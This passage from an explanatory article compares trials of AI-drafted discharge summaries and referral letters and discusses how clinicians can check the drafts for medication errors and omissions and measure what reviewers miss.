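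The Kyoto trial is the best evidence in favour of editing. Seventeen physicians wrote documents for other clinicians about six simulated eye patients, either manually or by editing drafts from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Specialists rated overall quality from 0 to 10. Edited discharge summaries averaged 7.8, manually written ones 6.9 and unedited drafts 6.0. For referral letters the figures were 8.0, 6.8 and 5.3. Only one specialist rated each case, and in the main analysis edited documents scored significantly higher than manually written ones for referral letters but not for discharge summaries. Drafts from a weaker system probably leave more for a reviewer to improve. The model in Seoul was trained on the hospital's own notes, while the one in Kyoto filled in a template.

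### How much time is left for checking

The physicians in Seoul took a median of 32 seconds to finish a note by editing the AI draft, compared with 69.5 seconds by hand. They had already written up the same patients that day, so a doctor seeing a case for the first time might need longer. Half a minute is enough to read and tidy a short note, but not to look up each statement.

The department in Seoul has about 60,000 visits a year, and emergency physicians discharge roughly 70% of the patients. If each of those 42,000 notes took 35 seconds less, the hospital would save about 410 hours a year. One extra minute of checking per note would add 700 hours, more than the time saved.

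Longer documents leave more room to save time. In Kyoto, a discharge summary took about seven and a half minutes by hand and about a minute less with an AI draft, while referrals took almost a minute longer with one. Neither difference was statistically significant. Nation.Cymru's *AI cuts time spent writing clinic letters by 70% in Welsh NHS trial* (2026) reports a larger effect from a small trial in Cardiff, where critical care clinicians spent 54% less time writing discharge letters. That reduction could reflect faster writing or lighter checking, so a hospital should also want to know the error rate before judging the trial a success.

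AI drafts can help doctors even when they don't save time. In Stanford's pilot, hospital doctors could use, edit or ignore drafts that arrived overnight, and epocrates reports that the main benefit may have been a lighter mental load and less burnout. The researchers warned that hospitals could lose this benefit by expecting doctors to see more patients. That expectation would also shorten reviews.

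In a master's thesis at MIT, Reyes (2026) argues that existing systems for discharge instructions need so much review that their benefits disappear. Reyes develops a small formal language for instructions, in a format designed for clinicians to verify. This seems better than asking doctors to read fluent prose more suspiciously, since a structured entry with a drug, dose and frequency is much easier to compare with a prescription.

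### Where a reviewer should look first

A reviewer who has a few minutes per letter should start with the instructions the patient will act on, comparing every medicine, dose and instruction to stop with the discharge prescription, and every appointment with the booking system. Williams and colleagues' study of emergency summaries written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supports this order, because inaccuracies and hallucinations were most common in the plan, while omissions were concentrated in the history and the physical examination.

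The reviewer should start from the prescription, not the letter, or they will miss omissions such as the apixaban left out of version C. They should check expanded abbreviations next, because clinicians missed many of them in the paediatric trial. Automated fact checks could flag other doubtful sentences. In Stanford's system, each statement has a link to its source note, so a reviewer can check it without searching the chart.

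*Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a 2026 study protocol for patient-facing texts, requires the treating physician to compare each AI-generated document with the discharge report and the discharge interview, then class it as suitable, suitable with minor corrections, or not suitable. Unsuitable documents never reach the patient. The physician also records factual errors, omissions, hallucinations and contradictions of the source in separate entries and rates their severity. This takes time, but it makes the reviewer consider omissions, which requiring only a signature does not.

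Hospitals also need to measure what reviewers miss. Yesil recommends comparing the model's unedited output with the final record. This comparison shows only what changed, so someone must also mark the errors in a sample of the original drafts, preferably without seeing the edits. The hospital can then calculate the share of each type of error that reviewers corrected. For errors too rare to turn up in a sample, it could plant a known mistake, such as a reversed drug instruction, in a few practice drafts that the system cannot release, and count how many clinicians sign them.
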